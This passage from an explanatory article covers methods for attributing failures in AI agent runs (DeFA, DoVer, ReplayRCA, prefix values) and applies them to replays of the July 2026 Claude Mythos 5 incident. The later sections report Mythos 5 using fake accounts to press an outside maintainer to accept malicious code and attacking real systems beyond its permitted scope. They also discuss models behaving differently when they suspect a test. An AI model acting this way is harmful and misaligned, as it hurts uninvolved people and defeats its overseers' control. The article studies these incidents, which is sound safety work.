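*Who&When Pro* does not rely on annotators to locate errors. The researchers created its 12,326 failed runs by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and then inserting an error, so they know where each failure began. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs. But the all-at-once method scored 69.7% on the same sample, nearly four times its score on the original benchmark, so inserted errors may be much easier to find than natural ones. The logs also seem to be shorter than those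 in the original benchmark.

### What the labels measure

Uncertain labels partly explain the low scores on the original benchmark. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the logs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some of which had more than one problem. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were both at fault, and in seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

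Numbering the steps in the prompt and reminding the model of the annotators' guidelines also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% on the part of the benchmark with hand-built systems.

High scores can also mislead. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that on some test sets, always choosing the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time. Many of those failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up while success is still possible, and the convention is to label the step where it gave up as the error.

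They also looked for steps that had made success impossible. After each change the agent made to a database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, and on those the last-step rule did hardly better than chance.

### Editing a step and running on

DoVer, a method by Ma and colleagues, tests its diagnoses. It splits a failed run's log into attempts, and a model identifies a suspected mistake in each. DoVer then rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that point and runs the system from there three times. Of these runs, 17.6% succeeded on tasks from Who&When and 49% on a set of maths problems.

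The researchers count a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but get hardly any further. In one refuted case, the model had blamed the web agent for not finding a file that was already open. For the harder Who&When tasks, which come from the GAIA benchmark, the edits confirmed 16% of the diagnoses, partly confirmed 5% and refuted 21%. The other 58% were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the instruction, so a failed repair is weak evidence against a diagnosis.

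An edit can also come too late to undo what the agents have already done. If the shop corrects step 7, the customer still has the false promise from step 6. To test an earlier step, the shop has to shorten the log and also restore its orders and outgoing messages to their state at that point.

### Why one successful rerun proves little

A step counts as decisive if correcting it leads to a single successful run. That test would be reliable if the rest of the run were predictable. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this predictability in *Repair or Resample?* on 536 failed runs of web tasks, with the temperature at 0. When they restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure came back 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

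A rerun can also succeed by luck. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the data, but on one rerun they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, which was correct.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They restore the exact state before a step, insert a model's proposed correction and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

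$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

where *a*′ is the correction, *a*ₜ is the original action and *Y* is 1 for a success.

The placebo matters because a restart alone can fix a run. When they restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% succeeded, even though they had chosen failures that rarely went away when the agent restarted from an early point. Suppose the shop's seven-step run recovers at that rate from every step. If the shop tries a useless edit at each step and reruns once per edit, at least one edit will appear to work about 90% of the time. A useless edit would pass even DoVer's rule of two successes in three about 19% of the time. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, the shop would need more than 30 runs with the correction and as many with the placebo to detect a correction that works 60% of the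 time.

In one test case, most models chose to correct an email at step 43. The agent then usually succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five with the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which made things worse. The agent failed all five runs after that change, but succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action at that step.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51 points across 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The score for any one failure is also rough. With five runs on each side, its standard error is around 30 points when both success rates are near 50%.

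Luan and colleagues ran a similar control. Editing a step with visible symptoms repaired 20.2% of their failures in one attempt, while editing a random step repaired 3.7%. The steps with symptoms also got more specific instructions, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of giving better advice. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that needs no correction. It has the agent choose again at one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, using Shapley values for steps that interact. The paper tests the method only on artificial cases.

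### The chance of success after each step

With enough reruns, an investigator can measure where a run was lost without first guessing at the mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart a coding agent many times from different points of its own failed run. The share of successes estimates *V*(*h*ₜ), the chance of success given the history *h*ₜ up to step *t*. The loss at each step is

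$$\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

For the shop's run, invented results might look like this:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 80% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Opening the wrong order lowered the agent's chance of success by 45 of the 80 percentage points. Step 5 lowered it by another 20, because until then the coordinator might still have noticed the helmet. The losses always add up to the agent's original chance of success, so several steps can each account for part of the failure.

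Shen and colleagues measured 47 failed runs of one agent on real programming tasks. In 30 of them, no single step accounted for half the loss in the chance of success, so it made little sense to look for one decisive step. The largest drop, where there was one, usually came early, before the agent had edited any code. In one run, the chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program.

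Four OpenAI models then read the same logs and gave 162 labels, only seven of which were on steps within the measured drop in the chance of success. The researchers tested 95 of the labelled steps directly, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. The two newest models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator almost never made that error, but the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels. People and models both tend to mark the point where a wrong idea becomes visible in the text.

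This precision is expensive:

| Method | Work for each failed run |
|---|---|
| DeFA | About 9 model calls, no reruns |
| DoVer, on GAIA tasks | About 12 partial reruns |
| ReplayRCA | 10 partial reruns for each diagnosis |
| Prefix values | About 331 partial reruns |

Even 331 reruns don't reliably identify the exact step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the same step only 28% of the time.

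Every method that reruns an agent also depends on restoring the right starting point. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored identical snapshots of 24 situations in which tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with each other, but at a tool failure rate of 20% they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 situations. The snapshots had omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. They found that none of the earlier methods they reviewed had measured how faithful its replays were. Shen and colleagues did check each replayed step against the recording, and dropped the roughly one run in four they couldn't reconstruct.

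### From the step to the change behind it

A correct step label shows where a run failed, but not which change made that failure likely. Suppose a recent commit shortened the coordinator's prompt and removed the instruction "Always name the product". Since then, the order agent has had to guess which order the coordinator means. Failure attribution would correctly identify the order agent and step 2, but the cause is the change to the coordinator's prompt. A model switch could also cause this failure, even if every prompt stayed the same.

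Labels from many runs could narrow the search. The shop could run the old and new versions 1,000 times each, label every failure and count them by kind:

| Decisive step | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Order agent opens the wrong order | 4 | 41 |
| Policy agent finds the wrong page | 6 | 7 |
| Coordinator miscounts the days | 5 | 6 |
| Other | 5 | 6 |
| All failures | 20 | 60 |

In these invented results, one kind of step accounts for 37 of the 40 extra failures. The labels don't have to be very accurate to show this. If a judge names the right agent 72% of the time, as DeFA did, it would still attribute about 27 of those 37 failures to the order agent. However, the judge has to make similar errors on both versions. If the new version writes longer messages, for instance, the judge may label its failures differently.

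In a Bayesian search such as Git bayesect's, the shop could then give more weight to commits that affect what the order agent reads. It could also design a test with fewer, shorter runs. If 80 of every 1,000 customers have two recent orders, the error rate among them rose from 5% to 51%, and about a dozen runs of each version on such customers would be enough to detect the increase. Each run could stop after step 2.

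These runs would have to start at the beginning, because the log saved up to step 1 already contains the coordinator's vague request. If they resumed from that log and tested only the order agent's next action, the order agent would fail under every version of the coordinator's prompt, and the search would miss the commit that caused the problem.

Nobody appears to have tested such a search. The studies above score diagnoses of individual runs, and none uses its labels to find a change between versions of a system. The closest evidence comes from using diagnoses to improve agents. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a program that rewrites an agent's instructions, and the agent's success rate on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program used its own diagnoses. Ma and colleagues found from their inconclusive cases that the web agent couldn't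 jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files properly, and fixing both problems made three more tasks solvable. In both studies any improvement counted as a success, whereas a search for the commit that caused a failure can return a plausible one and still be wrong.

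## Replaying a single incident with Claude Mythos 5, July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in Britain. The investigators had to explain a single event rather than a rise in failure rate between two versions. They restarted the run from partway through, changed what the model had been told, and counted how often the attack continued.

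### What happened

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In this test, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave the model access to the open internet, which was AISI's standard practice at the time, and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work.

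Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a public software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model continued after another developer warned about the code, and stopped only when it ran out of tokens. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

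AISI had run seven models 122 times in all. Ten of those runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, and nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Some tasks had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to use the forbidden network in seven of its ten runs with such instructions.

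### Restarting the run from its own summary

The run was too long for the model's context window, so the harness compacted it by summarizing earlier turns. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays that started from the summary made just before the model submitted its malicious code. The researchers edited part of that summary, kept the rest and the task the same, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of every tool call, so nothing reached the internet.

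The edits were 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person, that the model was on the live internet, or that the attack was out of scope. Some of them also removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. The researchers ran the model 25 times each with 0, 2, 4, and so on up to all 16 clarifications, for a total of 225 runs.

The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, though with that many runs the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The clarifications did change what the model said when the researchers stopped it and asked. Once it had about four, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The false belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore doesn't explain why the attack continued, although the model often gave it as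 a reason.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the end of the summary, and the attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs. In it, they repeated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, forbade any attempt to influence the maintainer, and told the model to undo what it had done. The section was also the last thing the model read. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered, but one of the 16 clarifications had already put the maintainer out of scope without any effect.

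The replays did not measure how much the wording of the original summary contributed. That summary called the people involved "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every version, including the one with no clarifications. The replays also start after the model had made a fake account and approached the maintainer, so they test whether it would continue an attack, not whether it would begin one. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing.

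### Comparing Mythos 5 with newer models

To see how often models begin such attacks, the same team built 100 simulated security tasks. Each run starts from a summary of earlier failed attempts, with a target that is in scope. This table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
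| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates have different explanations. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited harm or scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more context.

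Anthropic's later models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave worse in ordinary use, so the comparison can't separate greater safety from greater awareness of being tested.

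Test awareness alone could explain Opus 5's 1% attack rate only if the model suspected a test in about 98% of runs. This assumes that it never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks about as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60% of runs. If it suspected a test in only 90% of runs and never attacked in those, it would have attacked in 10% of the rest, which would still be a large improvement on 60%. Suspicion is hard to measure, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Looking only at runs with no stated suspicion doesn't solve this, because those runs may come from more convincing scenarios or from ones where an attack is less tempting.

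A different kind of awareness could raise the rate, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the tool results as fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to compare with the other figures.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better training, while AISI says it can't rule out test awareness. Anthropic reported one relevant experiment in September, in which adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training. This is better evidence than a comparison of released models because it varies the training directly, but a model could recognize that evaluation as a test too.

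### The incidents with accidental internet access

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

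The model had plenty of signs that it was working on real systems. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated about 1% of them as real.

Anthropic also replayed parts of this run. When the model got stronger evidence of a real internet just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, the same as without the stronger evidence. But adding one line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet cut uploads by the original route to 0%, although the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

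That last result seems to contradict AISI's, since the AISI clarifications also said that the internet was live. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next decision, before the model had committed to the attack. AISI's clarifications were inside a long summary, and the attack was already under way. Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the input, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it.

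Replays also showed that one good outcome had been partly luck. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled that run, the model usually kept attacking.

### The chance that a change was needed

Suppose again that an update raised the online shop's rate of forbidden refund promises from 2% to 6%, and one customer has complained about such a promise. The probability that the update was needed for it is

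$$P=\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{6-2}{6}\approx 67\%$$

where *r*₁ is the failure rate with the change and *r*₀ the rate without it. Out of every 60 failures under the new version, 20 would have happened anyway and 40 would not.

Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking. In causal inference, the quantity it estimates is called the probability of necessity. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl define this in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000) as the chance that a failure that occurred with the change in place would not have occurred without it. They show that the fraction equals this probability if the change prevented no failures and nothing else relevant differed between the two groups.

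An update usually prevents some failures as well as causing others. All the rows below have 20 failures per 1,000 conversations under the old version and 60 under the new one:

| Fail under both versions | Fail only under the new one | Fail only under the old one | Chance the update was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 100% |

If the update prevented failures, 67% is too low. The shop can't tell which row is true from its two failure rates, so it should treat 67% as a minimum, as long as nothing else differed.

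When something else did differ, the true figure can be lower or higher. Suppose the new version went live in January, when more customers dispute returns, and the old version would have failed 5% of the time on January's conversations. The chance falls to (6 − 5)/6, or 17%. If January's conversations were easier and the old version would have failed only 1% of the time, the chance rises to 83%. The right value for *r*₀ is the failure rate the old version would have had on the same conversations, which the shop can measure by running both versions on them.

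The 67% is also an average over all failures, so it becomes less useful as the shop learns more about the complaint. Suppose a tenth of conversations are disputes, and the update raised the failure rate in those from 10% to 50% but left it at 1.1% elsewhere. The overall rates are still 2% and 6%. For a promise made in a dispute, the chance that the update was needed is 80%, and for any other promise it is zero.

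The shop can take this furthest by replaying the customer's own conversation. One successful rerun proves little, so the shop should run both versions many times and put the two failure rates into the formula. If the old version fails in 30 of 100 runs and the new version in 60, the chance that the change caused the failure is at least 50%.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a further problem in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). An exposure can bring forward an illness that would have happened anyway, so it contributes to cases without increasing their number. Similarly, an update could make the assistant promise a refund in its second message instead of its sixth. If the shop counts failures per conversation, the rate stays the same and the formula gives zero, even though the update affected all of those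 failures.

### Joint causes in the July incident

The same formula works for AISI's replays, with the original condition in place of the update:

| Condition | Attacks with it | Attacks after changing it | Chance it was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information that the maintainer was real | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No explicit order to leave the maintainer alone | 100% | 12% | 88% |
| Mythos 5's weights, compared with Opus 5.5's | 100% | 0% | 100% |

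These figures measure only whether the attack continued, and 25 runs is a small sample. For the missing order, anything from about 69% to 97% fits the data. The last row also depends on which model replaces Mythos 5 and which test is used. Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it recognized an evaluation. With Opus 5 as the replacement, the figure from AISI's 100 tasks is 98%. In Anthropic's simulation of its September case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time, so the figure with either as the replacement is only 63%.

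Mythos 5 could not have reached a real maintainer without internet access, so the probability for internet access is also 100%, and no experiment is needed to establish it. The percentages add up to far more than 100, much as removing interacting training changes one at a time overstated their total effect. The configuration and the model were both necessary, so this kind of calculation cannot be used to single out either one as the cause.

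People usually pick one cause anyway, and they tend to pick whatever departed from normal. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described this habit in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Oxygen is necessary for every fire, but an investigator normally blames a dropped cigarette. But if the fire breaks out in a factory that keeps oxygen out of its process, the investigator blames the oxygen.

In AISI's test, internet access was normal, so the model's behaviour stands out. In the September cases, the access itself was the mistake, and in July Anthropic had described those incidents as "closer to operational failures". After its replays and other analyses, Anthropic put much more weight on the model's biased reasoning and recklessness, though the facts about the network hadn't changed. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it expects Claude to behave well when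 other protections fail.

Others judge the incidents by different standards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks nobody should run such tests without monitoring. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes him as saying that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". AISI, quoted by Cyber Daily, acknowledged that tasks without an apparent solution had pushed models towards more transgressive methods. It said testers had not previously known that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such methods. By that earlier standard, it was normal to omit those instructions, so the attack was unexpected. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, so an investigator of the same incident today would probably first ask who had connected the test to the internet.
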